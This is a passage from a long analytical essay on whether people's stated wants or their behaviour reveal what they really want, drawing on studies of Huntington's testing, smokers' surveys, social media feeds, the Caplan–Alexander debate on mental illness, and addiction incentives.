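where p is his true risk, Ω is what bad planning costs him if he is ill, δ is how much he values pleasant anticipation, and C is the cost of the test. If Ω is 0.5 and δ is 0.3, the test is worth 0.10 to him when his risk is 50% and 0.14 when it is 70%. A fairly small cost or inconvenience could put him off. If he values anticipation more than good planning, he will never take the test, even for free.

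This fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their signs of the disease got worse. It also makes declining the test a reasonable choice, because on this reading people who decline want both to be healthy and to go on expecting good health. A doctor who insisted on telling them would be taking away something they value. The results also count against the view that these people only say they are optimistic, since they appear to base their retirement plans on that optimism. But people generally keep working when they haven't made up their minds about anything, which weakens this inference.

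A wish for privacy may play some part. Many people pay for the test themselves even though insurance would cover it, and Oster and her colleagues think they do this to keep the result private. But because people can pay privately, fear of exposure doesn't easily explain why so few take the test.

The most serious rival explanation is brain damage, which involves no wish. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages regions of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients underrate their own difficulties but judge other people's accurately. In one study of people who knew they carried the gene, and so had no comforting uncertainty left to protect, half of those who developed visible symptoms weren't aware of them at first.

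Klinowski and Paulsen also found a pattern in the data of Oster and her colleagues that the model can't explain. In the model, a person whose risk gets high enough has to stop believing that he is certainly healthy, so the share of people who report no risk should never rise as symptoms get worse. But that share was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. Oster and her colleagues had noted that people with only slight symptoms, who were unlikely to be too impaired to understand the question, also failed to revise their estimates. But Klinowski and Paulsen cite evidence that awareness can start to fail ten years or more before diagnosis. They accept that this explanation can't cover everyone, because many of the people who declined the test didn't carry the gene and had nothing wrong with their brains. A wish to go on hoping remains the more natural reading for them, and for the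 shop owner, who also has a healthy brain as far as anyone knows.

### Deceived about one's own wants

The experiments all deal with beliefs about outside facts or about one's own health and ability. In *Practical Self-Deception*, Funkhouser (2012) argues that people can deceive themselves in the same sense about their desires, emotions, values and ways of life. One of his examples is a boy who loved drawing more than anything else until his father taught him that art was impractical and unmanly. He suppressed his interest and made himself value business instead. Now he calls the arts a waste of time, but he catches himself doodling and is moved by paintings despite what he says. Another example is a doctor whose parents pushed her towards medicine from an early age. She is good at her work but has no passion for it, and whenever she has doubts, she turns her attention to the value of helping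 the sick.

Funkhouser gives five conditions, which he takes to be at least close to necessary and sufficient. The person has a motive to be in some state, such as valuing business. He is in a state that conflicts with it. He lacks adequate reason to be in the state he aims at. He uses deceptive means to get there, such as ignoring alternatives or dwelling on the few points in its favour. He has some success. Pedrini suggested to Funkhouser that such a person must still deceive himself about a belief, such as that he values business. Funkhouser replies that the belief is often only a consequence. An unhappy woman who forces herself to smile is trying to be happy, and if she becomes a little happier and notices it, her belief is true.

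The student with the thesis chapter may be like the doctor. Her parents wanted her to get the degree, and she may have spent years trying to want it too. If she has partly succeeded, she half wants it, and "I want to finish" is partly true rather than a lie. The question of whether she really wants the degree may then have no clear answer.

A smoker can be wrong about what she wants in a simpler way. Krstić reports David Patten's example of a smoker who does not notice that she is afraid of quitting. She sees that she keeps smoking and concludes that she must enjoy it. Becker's contented addict would describe herself the same way. A man who is ashamed of smoking might make the opposite error and persuade himself that he longs to quit.

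A person can sincerely misreport what he wants. Promising a smoker anonymity should help if he has been saying what his doctor wants to hear, but it won't give him a better understanding of his own motives. Chance's students still misjudged their abilities when they could earn money for accuracy. She could check their predictions by marking a second test, but investigators have no comparable test for whether a man wants to quit smoking.

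Observers can also misuse the possibility of self-deception to dismiss anything a person says about himself that doesn't suit them. Funkhouser's examples are persuasive because he supplies other evidence, such as the doodling and the doctor's doubts since her teens. Without such evidence, a friend who tells the student she has never wanted her degree is only preferring his own reading to hers.

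## What people say they want when asked

When the smoker says he wants to quit, his wife and his doctor both have some reason to suspect that he is telling them what they want to hear. Researchers have also asked thousands of smokers whom they would never meet again, and most said they wanted to quit.

### How many smokers say they want to quit

The latest official American figures on the wish to quit smoking come from the 2022 round of an annual household survey, which covered 27,651 adults and had a response rate of 47.7%. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed the answers for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Among smokers, 67.7% said they wanted to stop completely. In the past year, 53.3% had tried, meaning they had stopped for more than a day in order to quit, or had quit altogether. Only 8.8% had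 succeeded, meaning they had gone at least six months without smoking.

The first percentage covers only people who still smoked, while the other two also include people who had quit during the year. The 67.7% therefore leaves out people who wanted to quit and had succeeded by the time they were interviewed. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) reports that in the same survey for 2024, 55% had tried to quit and about 11% had succeeded. These figures are adjusted for age, so the small rises since 2022 may not be real. The report gives no new figure for how many people wanted to quit.

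How many people say they want to quit also depends on the wording of the question. Asking about stopping "completely" excludes smokers who would only like to cut down. The CDC reports that 65.3% of American school pupils who used tobacco in 2021 were "seriously thinking about quitting" all tobacco products. One American survey of 2014–15 used a much lower threshold, counting smokers as interested in quitting if they chose anything from 2 to 10 on a ten-point scale. Smokers who chose 2 had little interest in quitting, so it would not be surprising if they kept smoking.

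The age groups most likely to say they want to quit aren't always the most likely to have tried. Among smokers aged 18 to 24, 56.5% wanted to quit but 74.4% had tried. Among those aged 45 to 64, who include our smoker, 69.9% wanted to quit, 47.5% had tried and 5.6% had succeeded. The margins of error for the younger group are wide, and some of those who had tried no longer smoked. But older smokers may also have failed so often that they no longer try, even though they still want to quit.

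Success is an even poorer guide to who wants to quit. About two-thirds of smokers wanted to quit, both among those who left school without a diploma and among those with a graduate degree, but the success rate was 4.0% in the first group and 16.8% in the second. Graduates may find quitting easier. Access to help also varies. Among people who tried to quit, 20.4% of those without insurance used counselling or medication, compared with 38.3% overall.

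### What discontented smokers regret

Pechacek, Nayak and colleagues (2017), in *Reassessing the importance of ‘lost pleasure’ associated with smoking cessation*, used a 2015 online survey of 1,284 American smokers. About 72% agreed that if they had it to do over again, they wouldn't have started, and about 85% felt somewhat or very addicted. Respondents also said when, if ever, they planned to quit. Pechacek and colleagues combined the three answers into an index of discontent, and rated 59.8% of smokers "very high" and another 22.5% "high". Only 3.6% were in the lowest group, who might be said to have chosen to go on smoking.

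Other surveys have found as much regret or more. Pechacek and colleagues cite a 2012 Gallup poll in which 88% of American smokers said they wished they had never started, and a 2002 report by Action on Smoking and Health, a British campaign group, which put the figure for regret at 83%.

Pechacek and colleagues built the index for a dispute about regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration has to compare the costs and benefits of any new tobacco rule. When it analyzed graphic warnings on cigarette packs, it suggested cutting the expected health benefits by half or more to account for the pleasure people would lose by quitting. A group of health economists proposed estimating that loss from smokers who were more likely to be choosing rationally, such as those with a college degree or without a strong dependence on nicotine. This reduced the deduction to between 5% and 20%. Pechacek and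 colleagues think regulators could drop the deduction altogether. They believe very few smokers would be worse off overall if a rule led them to quit, and far more would escape a habit that makes them miserable.

Pechacek and colleagues' scoring makes some smokers look more miserable than they are. They describe the "very high" group as wanting to quit within a year, but their rule also admits people who plan to quit "someday, but not within the next year". A smoker can score "high" if he feels somewhat addicted, plans to quit someday, and neither agrees nor disagrees that he regrets starting. He can also score "high" if he regrets starting but doesn't feel addicted and never plans to quit. It is much harder to get into the lowest group. The share of smokers who said they never planned to quit, 15.1%, was four times the share in that group.

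A person can also regret having started without wanting to stop. Someone who regrets moving abroad may not want to move back once his children have settled at school. Becker and Murphy's rational addict could likewise wish he had never taken up smoking and still think the next cigarette is worth having, given his past smoking.

Among people who smoked one to five cigarettes a day, 69.5% had high or very high discontent, compared with 91.0% of those who smoked 11 to 15. This makes it harder to infer a preference directly from consumption, since people who smoked more because they liked it more would be expected to complain less. Part of the difference may come from the index, because feeling addicted raises the score and heavier smokers probably feel more addicted. Pechacek and colleagues also cite evidence that ex-smokers report being happier, but the people who enjoyed smoking least may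 have been the first to quit.

### The charge that talk is cheap

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, attaches little weight to what smokers tell surveys. Its paper *Talk is cheap* replies to the health economist Zack Cooper, who had defended paying people to live more healthily. Cooper argued that payments would help smokers act on their own preferences, since the vast majority say they want to quit. *Talk is cheap* answers that smokers say this because it is respectable and makes a smoker "at least a repentant sinner". It compares them to residents who tell pollsters they would never use a big supermarket, which then flourishes once it opens.

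The IEA presents evidence that smokers under-report even what they buy. For most goods, the purchases people report in household spending surveys roughly match what shops sell. But the surveys capture less than half of recorded cigarette purchases in Britain and less than 40% in America.

Embarrassment is a plausible explanation, although the surveys may also miss some heavy smokers. But a man might hide his cigarettes because he is ashamed of failing to quit, or because he means to go on smoking and would rather not discuss it. The missing purchases are a reason to treat the 67.7% with caution, since they show that smokers' answers about smoking can be unreliable, but they don't show that the wish to quit is false.

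About a third of the smokers in the American household survey didn't say they wanted to quit, so the pressure to give the respectable answer can't be overwhelming. Discontent was also widespread in the online survey, where people answered on a screen. Some people may give the respectable answer even there, and others may be sincere but wrong about what they want.

Whether someone uses an option is poor evidence of whether he wanted to have it, so the supermarket example helps the IEA less than it seems to. A resident may sincerely prefer a town without a supermarket and still shop there once it opens, because it is cheap and the butcher has closed. Similarly, Gul and Pesendorfer's smoker would rather have no cigarettes in the house but smokes them if they are there.

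A reader commenting on the IEA's post suggested that asking smokers about a near date would be a better test. According to this reader, 77% of smokers say they want to stop, but only 5% say they want to stop within a month. The reader gives no source for the 5%. Pechacek and colleagues report a similar but smaller drop. About 85% of the smokers in their survey planned to quit at some time, 51% within a year and 16% within a month.

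A sceptic will conclude that most of these smokers don't much want to quit, or they would do it sooner. But someone who states a plan is also making a prediction, and a man who has failed four times may want to quit next month but not expect to manage it. The answers also don't fit the simplest kind of present bias, because a naive smoker who always believes he will quit tomorrow would have chosen the nearest date on the list. Most of these smokers either foresaw some difficulty or were in no hurry.

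The share of smokers who plan to quit is also roughly the same as the share who report trying. About half of those asked in 2015 planned to quit within a year, and 53.3% of those covered by the 2022 figures said they had tried within the past year. The surveys questioned different people, so we can't tell whether the smokers who planned to quit were the ones who tried. The attempts are also self-reported, and many may have lasted only a couple of days. Still, if the reports are even roughly true, a great many smokers have done something harder than saying they want to quit.

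In the comments, someone who appears to have written the IEA's post says that he gave up smoking and found it "awfully hard". He gave a friend a banknote to keep if the friend ever saw him smoking. Another commenter quotes a study by Martin Jarvis that classed 16% of smokers as "hardcore". These smokers had gone less than a day without cigarettes in five years, hadn't tried to quit in the past year, and neither wanted nor intended to. The commenter adds, "That is me." This commenter's words and conduct agree, and nobody has any reason to dispute what they want.

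### Regret about unwritten chapters

Procrastination is harder to survey than smoking, because there is no easy way to count what someone has put off. A researcher could ask people how often they delay things they meant to do, and whether they wish they had started earlier. The student would score high on both, and so would a classmate who works best close to a deadline but has learned to apologise for it. A researcher who asks these questions also assumes that the plan expresses what a person wants and that the delay is a failure, which is the point in dispute.

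It would help to know whether regret predicts later change. Suppose that every Friday a researcher asks the student and her classmates how much they regret the week's delays, and a week later counts the pages each has written since. If the most regretful then wrote more than others who had been equally far behind, their regret would seem to express a want that affects what they do, although fear of failing could produce the same pattern. If they wrote no more than the others, we would learn less, because they might never have wanted to write, or they might have wanted to and been weak-willed, as they claim.

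Pechacek and colleagues analysed a single survey and didn't follow smokers over time, so we can't tell from their index whether a discontented smoker is more likely to quit than a contented one.

### Feeds that people use and say they don't want

Social media companies have a great deal of evidence about what people do. Many of them choose what to show a user by predicting what she will click on, reply to or linger over, which treats her engagement as a sign of what she wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been sensible.

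Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. While still interested, the forward-looking self gets an average value v from each post, and it would get W from spending the same time elsewhere. After each post, it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self carries on with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content.

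A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until the forward-looking self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) posts on average, each worth v − W to her. In the second, the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W. The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected value to her, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

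If S would be negative, she doesn't visit. The table compares four feeds using the illustrative values v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit (T) | Value per visit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds both keep her for ten posts, but one is worth nothing to her and the other is worth twice as much as the original. A company that measured only the length of her visits couldn't tell them apart. If it made the third feed slightly more moreish, her use would drop from ten posts to none, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes her account. But moreish posts may also be more valuable, in which case use and satisfaction can rise together up to a point.

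The result depends on a normative assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, so they give no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra posts. Someone who thinks idle scrolling has some value could count that pleasure and reach a different verdict on the third feed. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user foresees how long she will get stuck, so visiting never leaves her worse off on average. A naive user, who expects to leave as soon as she has had enough, could keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off.

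Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared use with stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

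Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one, so by that measure they preferred it. But the users Milli and colleagues surveyed didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. This finding about preferences applies only to political tweets. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users said the algorithm's selection made them happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

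The IEA could object that saying you dislike hostile tweets is another respectable answer. But Milli and colleagues, who published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, also built a feed from the tweets that each user had rated most highly. This feed was less angry and hostile, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's politics. People who only wanted to make a good impression would probably have asked to hear more from the other side.

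Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants were asked to design a feed for an imaginary person. They made it more reliable than a feed built for engagement, and found it more satisfying. The study can't show how common this conflict is, because it excluded people without it. Choices made for somebody else may also reflect what people approve of more than what they want.

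Northwestern University (2026) reports a longer trial that changed what people actually saw. Over two months, it compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. If they had wanted the toxic posts, they should have enjoyed it less. However, the researchers again relied on what people said in weekly surveys.

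Asking people in more detail what they want doesn't reliably produce a feed they prefer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed to a baseline 40% of the time and preferred the baseline 38% of the time. Many felt strongly one way or the other. The interviews may have failed to draw out what some participants wanted, or some may have described a feed they admired but then found dull to read.

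## What changes when prices, rewards and threats change

An observer who trusts neither the smoker's answers nor his purchases can change the consequences of smoking and watch what he does. A tax can raise the price of each pack, a clinic can pay him not to smoke, and his wife can threaten to leave. If he then stops, he evidently could have stopped before. Some economists go further and conclude that he had been smoking because he wanted to.

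### A gun to the head

The economist Bryan Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, applies this argument to most of psychiatry. He follows the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who regarded a diagnosis of mental illness as a moral judgment on someone's conduct. Szasz compared it to complaining about a working television because one dislikes the programme. Caplan restates the idea using consumer theory, which explains behaviour by preferences and budget constraints. In his account, flu tightens a constraint, because a man who has it can't walk as far in a day, while a heavy drinker has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things, including his job and his family. Few alcoholics admit to such priorities, which Caplan finds unsurprising because expressing regret is an excellent way to escape punishment and blame.

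For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes what he calls the gun-to-the-head test: "Can we change a person's behavior purely by changing his incentives?" If we can, the person was able to act differently all along but preferred not to. If pointing a gun at alcoholics makes them stop drinking, sobriety was already one of their options. If the gun makes no difference, it is highly likely, though not certain, that they can't stop, just as a paralysed man can't walk at gunpoint.

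Hardly anyone runs this experiment, so Caplan relies on milder incentives. He cites Jan van Ours's study of opium in the Dutch East Indies, which found that people buy noticeably less of a hard drug when its price rises. He also cites Stephen Higgins and Nancy Petry on programmes that reward people for abstaining, and concludes that many heavy users will stop abruptly for a moderate sum.

If threatened with a gun, the smoker would presumably not light his cigarette, and the student would write her chapter. This counts against the view that they literally can't do otherwise. It doesn't show that they act on their own judgment, because the weak-willed person philosophers describe can also do otherwise. Bratman's Sam could stop drinking if someone threatened him, and he would still say that he had thought it best to abstain. Caplan infers "he preferred to drink" from "he could have abstained"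 by assuming that people prefer whatever they freely do.

Caplan also allows that a model of several selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, which might cover the smoker, but not a hardened addict whose only wish is to be left alone. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that this concedes nearly everything, because most people with such disorders want to be rid of them. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answered that he had never endorsed such models. He thought that if they mattered much in practice, a website where people stake money on their own resolutions would be a technology giant.

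The shop owner is harder to test. If threatened with a gun, he would open the bank's letters and say that the shop was failing, but he might not believe it. Alexander remarked that he sincerely believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere but would say otherwise to avoid electric shocks. Caplan replied with the case of the mathematician John Nash, who thought he was a godlike figure but behaved moderately enough to stay out of hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to think anything else, he would have expected to free himself whenever he liked. He infers that incentives affected how irrational Nash was, as well as how he behaved. But someone can believe he is godlike and still recognise that a hospital can confine him. The students in Chance's study went on overrating themselves when accuracy would have earned them money, which suggests that modest incentives don't always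 change beliefs.

### Itches, coughs and migraines

Alexander's first reply, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), compares two people. Alice has depression and attention-deficit disorder. Bob is an executive and marathon runner who has the flu this week. Both would like to work long hours and exercise, but both go home early and lie down. Caplan says that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob is constrained, but they behave the same way, so he can't be basing the distinction on their behaviour. Alexander adds that even the causes may be alike. People with flu lie down partly because the immune system signals the brain to save energy, and on one theory depression is the same signal occurring at the wrong time.

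Caplan answered that flu affects both what people can do and what they want to do. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight, and he doesn't feel like lifting any. Someone who is sick of his job has lost only the desire to work. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, objected that people with flu don't mind being able to lift less, and looked for illnesses in which people lose no ability. Alexander once had a form of shingles that caused a terrible itch without a visible rash, but he would have stopped scratching at gunpoint. He thinks that under the same threat he could also suppress a cough, and that someone with a migraine would leave her dark room for a loud party. By Caplan's test, these people have preferences for scratching, coughing and lying in the dark. Hardly anyone would accept that description, so the test seems to prove too much.

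Caplan could reasonably say that a shingles patient chooses to scratch and that only the itch is beyond the patient's control. But then one can also say that drinking is a choice and the craving isn't, and a drinker who asks a doctor for help may be complaining about the craving. On this view, addicts lose control of their desires but not their actions, so a smoker who says he can't stop is exaggerating, though he may be right that he can't stop wanting to smoke.

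Caplan tried to distinguish the two kinds of illness by how fast they respond to incentives. In a 2019 post on Econlib, an economics website, he granted that pressing a diabetic to lose weight can improve his condition, but said that this takes time. He argued that it makes sense to threaten a man with divorce unless he stops drinking right now, but that the same threat to a diabetic is silly. A parody published the next month, *The Flu Preference* (2019), applied his reasoning to a spouse who won't stop vomiting. Considering speed doesn't answer Alexander's examples either, because people can stop scratching at once. The test also doesn't fit some psychiatric patients. A reader who had worked in a psychiatric hospital described a depressed patient who badly wanted to go home. The doctor agreed to it as soon as they could talk without the patient crying, and the patient needed several days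 to manage fifteen minutes. This is one person's recollection, but the incentive was real, whereas the gun held to drinkers is hypothetical.

In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023), Alexander argued that preferences shade into constraints. He can run about five kilometres before he tires and stops. If a demon threatened to kill him, he might manage six, then seven, and if his family's lives were at stake, perhaps another hundred metres before he collapsed. It would be strange to say that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2, since the difficulty was of the same kind throughout. Similarly, it seems possible at every moment to hold one's breath for another second, yet no amount of money will get most people to three minutes.

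A threat that stops a smoker for an evening doesn't show that he could abstain for the rest of his life. But unlike holding one's breath, abstaining usually gets easier. Most withdrawal symptoms fade within about a month, and by 1999 half of all Americans who had ever smoked had quit.

Alexander also questioned whether anything could count against Caplan's theory. Some depressed people shoot themselves, choosing death over the ordinary life that the threat of being shot was supposed to make them adopt. Some psychotic people attack armed police who have warned them to stop. Caplan could say that these people preferred to die. But then every action would count as a preference, whether or not a threat could change it, and the test could not rule any out.

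### Goals and urges

In the Econlib post, Caplan also addressed the objection that nobody wants to be depressed or alcoholic. He distinguished preferences from meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. People with a certain gene dislike the taste of cilantro. They didn't choose the gene and might rather not have it, but they can eat cilantro and prefer not to. Similarly, Caplan expected that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. But he argued that until such a button exists, "you still are the preferences you really have", and these alcoholics prefer drinking to family harmony.

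Alexander finds the distinction useful but objects to calling both preferences. He calls a preference a goal if the person endorses having it and an urge if they would rather not have it. Suppose a machine beamed into Caplan's head an urge to slap himself in the face. He wouldn't enjoy it or think it sensible, but he would keep doing it until he lost his job and his friends. He would want to find the machine and destroy it, and Alexander thinks other people should help him. Alexander sees no difference in principle between this victim and a patient with shingles, or one whose obsessive hand-washing began with a throat infection.

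Borrowing loosely from research on how lampreys decide what to do, he then supposes that the brain compares the strengths of competing plans and carries out the strongest. In his example, a man wants to work and look after his family, but has crippling anxiety and every genetic risk factor for alcoholism. The table covers his treatment and relapse. Naltrexone is a drug that weakens the urge to drink.

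| What has happened so far | Strength of sobriety | Strength of drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has had no help | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes naltrexone and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| A therapist has him picture his family, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads Ainslie | 190 | 180 | Abstains |
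| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

In Alexander's scheme, the man's urge to drink starts out stronger than his plan to stay sober by 100. His boss's threat adds 20 to sobriety, which isn't enough to stop him by itself. Fear of death has a strength of 9,999, so threatening him with a gun would stop him at once. That would tell us very little about the man, since the gun would work just as well if the gap were 1,000. We would learn more if a small reward changed his behaviour, because the two plans would have to be nearly equal on that day.

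The table doesn't show which plan is the goal. The figures would be the same for a man who thought drinking with his friends was the best part of life and felt a nagging urge, left over from a strict childhood, to go home early. To call drinking the urge, Alexander has to know which desire the man endorses, and he learns that from what the man says, so Caplan's doubts about what drinkers say apply to this model too. Alexander answers that the deception would have to be absurdly elaborate. He describes a drinker who joins Alcoholics Anonymous, attends three times a week for three years, goes on one binge and then tries to kill himself from shame, which nobody would do just to excuse one evening. Caplan replies that guilt isn't a sign of disease, because Judas felt guilty too. That is a fair point about disease, but the guilt still suggests that the man cared about staying sober.

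People can also endorse or disown a desire because of what their neighbours think. Caplan bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill to change their attractions, and asks whether this shows that they are sick. Alexander accepts that his distinction has awkward results here. It also classes ordinary hunger as an urge in someone who wants to be as thin as a supermodel. One reader of the Econlib post suggested that a gay man who would have pressed Caplan's button in a hostile town might be quite content on an island where nobody minded. In the same thought experiment, the smoker would probably still press the button even if his wife and doctor stopped objecting, because he would still have cancer to fear. The student, on an island without her parents, might instead want to lose the urge to write.

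### Paying people for clean tests

Researchers have run many trials of the payments Caplan had in mind, which clinicians call contingency management. Patients typically give urine samples and receive vouchers, prizes or cash for each drug-free one. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a 2021 review, covers 74 trials with 10,444 adults taking medication for opioid addiction. In 22 of these trials, researchers rewarded patients for staying off stimulants such as cocaine. The programmes lasted about 17 weeks, and a patient who earned every reward could collect $14.51 a day on average. In 18 of the 22 trials, abstinence at the end of treatment was significantly higher among the rewarded patients. In the pooled results, they did better than the others by 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

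Many people who were using cocaine while in treatment stopped for less than the price of a restaurant meal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cocaine users have no control over whether they take it. But an average can't show that every patient was able to stop, and some of those who earned nothing may have tried. The patients had also come for treatment of an addiction, so many probably already wanted, at least somewhat, to be off drugs. Caplan would say that the reward raised the price of cocaine, since a patient who used it gave up his voucher, while Alexander would say that it slightly strengthened a goal the patients already had.

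The effect of payments mostly disappears when they end. *Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders* examined five earlier meta-analyses covering 84 studies and about 11,000 people. In the two it rated as moderate quality, rewarded patients did better by 0.54 standard deviations at the end of treatment but by only 0.08 at follow-up, a difference that could easily be zero. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes a similar result in a trial with 70 homeless smokers in the northeastern United States. Those who received rewards stayed off cigarettes for significantly longer than those who did not, but six months after the programme the two groups had similar abstinence rates.

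Caplan can easily explain this as people going back to what they preferred once they were no longer paid to abstain. Alexander can say that without the voucher to counter it, the urge was again strong enough to make people use. Present bias also explains it, because the voucher came within days while the benefits of a life without cocaine were still far off. It is slightly harder for Becker and Murphy to explain, because in their model weeks of abstinence wear down the stock left by past use, which should take some people below the tipping point for good. Perhaps the programmes were too short for that, or the stock builds up again quickly.

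Rewards have had mixed results in people with both a psychotic disorder and an addiction. *Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Contingency Management for Patients* (Destoop, Docx and colleagues, 2021) pooled five trials with 892 such patients and found that those who received rewards reported fewer days of drug use. In *Contingency Management for Dually Diagnosed Inpatients with Psychosis*, however, the share of urine samples containing drugs stayed the same before, during and after the rewards. The results may differ because patients can understate their drug use in their own reports but not in a urine sample. By Caplan's test, the hospital patients' failure to respond would suggest that they couldn't stop, but it might equally mean that the rewards were too small.

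### Cocaine or cash

Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, gave people who regularly used crack cocaine a choice between the drug and money. In the experiments, which he describes in *High Price* (2013), the participants weren't seeking treatment and lived on a hospital ward. They smoked a sample dose at the start of each session, and several times later in the day they could choose either the same dose or $5 in cash or vouchers. They usually took the cocaine when the dose was large, and more often took the money when it was small. In later experiments, which also included methamphetamine users, Hart raised the alternative to $20, and participants almost always chose the money, although they wouldn't receive it until they left the ward.

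People who had just smoked crack thus turned down more of it for a payment weeks away. This counts against the view that a first dose makes the next one irresistible. It also counts against the simplest version of present bias, which predicts that people will undervalue delayed payments, although a large enough payment can still outweigh the drug. Hart's volunteers may have planned to spend the money on cocaine when they got out, in which case they were only postponing their use. And because they weren't seeking treatment, they may have resembled Caplan's hardened addict more than the smoker who has tried to quit four times.

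Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from soldiers. Heroin was cheap and pure in Vietnam, and in 1971 the US Army began testing men's urine before they flew home, keeping back those who failed. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues followed the men after their return. About a fifth of the enlisted men in her sample said they had been addicted in Vietnam. Only 5% of those men became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and only 12% did within three years, even counting brief relapses. Many more took heroin again without returning to regular use.

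When these soldiers went home, almost everything changed at once. Heroin cost more and was harder to find, and they had families and jobs. Caplan can point to the price, and Bernheim and Rangel to the cues, because an ex-soldier in Ohio doesn't see the barracks where he used to smoke heroin. The men may also have wanted heroin to get through the war and not wanted it afterwards. But the findings rule out the view that heroin addiction fixes what a person will do for the rest of his life.

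The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that the soldiers were less unusual than they seemed. In national surveys, most people who had ever met the criteria for drug dependence no longer did, and most had stopped without professional help, often because drugs had become incompatible with work or children. Doctors get a more pessimistic impression because people who can quit on their own never come to a clinic. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues later estimated from another American survey that half of the people who became dependent on cocaine recovered within about five years. The equivalent figure was about 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine.

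If the smoker became dependent at nineteen, about half of the people who started with him have stopped by now. Heyman argues that dependence often ends when people's circumstances give them better reasons to quit. But those who stopped may have had weaker cravings or more help, so their success doesn't prove that he could stop too. We also can't tell from a new father's recovery whether he stopped wanting cocaine or found a strong enough reason to resist a desire he had always disliked.

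Smokers show a good deal of control from day to day. They wait for the end of a film, walk to places where they may smoke, and fetch another lighter when the first one fails. The psychologist Reuven Dar and his colleagues studied 22 Orthodox Jewish smokers, who never smoke on the Sabbath, and asked them to abstain on an ordinary working day as well. Two objected, and the rest seem to have managed it. But short-term control doesn't show that smokers could quit, because people can also put off urinating until the end of a film and yet cannot give it up. The evidence that smoking is different is the millions of people who have stopped for years.

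### Taxes that smokers see coming

Economists have used cigarette prices to test whether smokers take the future into account. Because smoking is habit-forming in Becker and Murphy's model, a rational smoker who expects a higher price next year should cut down now, while one who ignores the future won't. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested this in 1994 with cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4% at first and by 7.5% in the long run, and that a 10% rise lasting one year reduces smoking by about 0.6% in the year before it happens.

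The effect of future prices is small, and the method may show one where none exists. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of analysis to groceries and found signs that people are rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges. They blamed the use of yearly totals, which tend to drift in ways that look like addiction.

Gruber and Kőszegi had better evidence, because they found that smokers cut down after a tax became law but before it took effect. But people with present bias would do that too, so the finding doesn't support one model over the other. The choice of model affects how high the tax should be. Gruber and Kőszegi calculated that even a mild present bias would justify a tax of at least a dollar a pack, on top of any charge for the harm smokers do to others.

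Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tried to decide between the models by finding out how smokers felt. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* combines data on cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada with surveys that asked people how happy they were. A tax changes who smokes, so comparing smokers before and after would compare different groups. Gruber and Mullainathan instead used characteristics such as age and education to predict who was likely to smoke. In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to everyone else when taxes rose.

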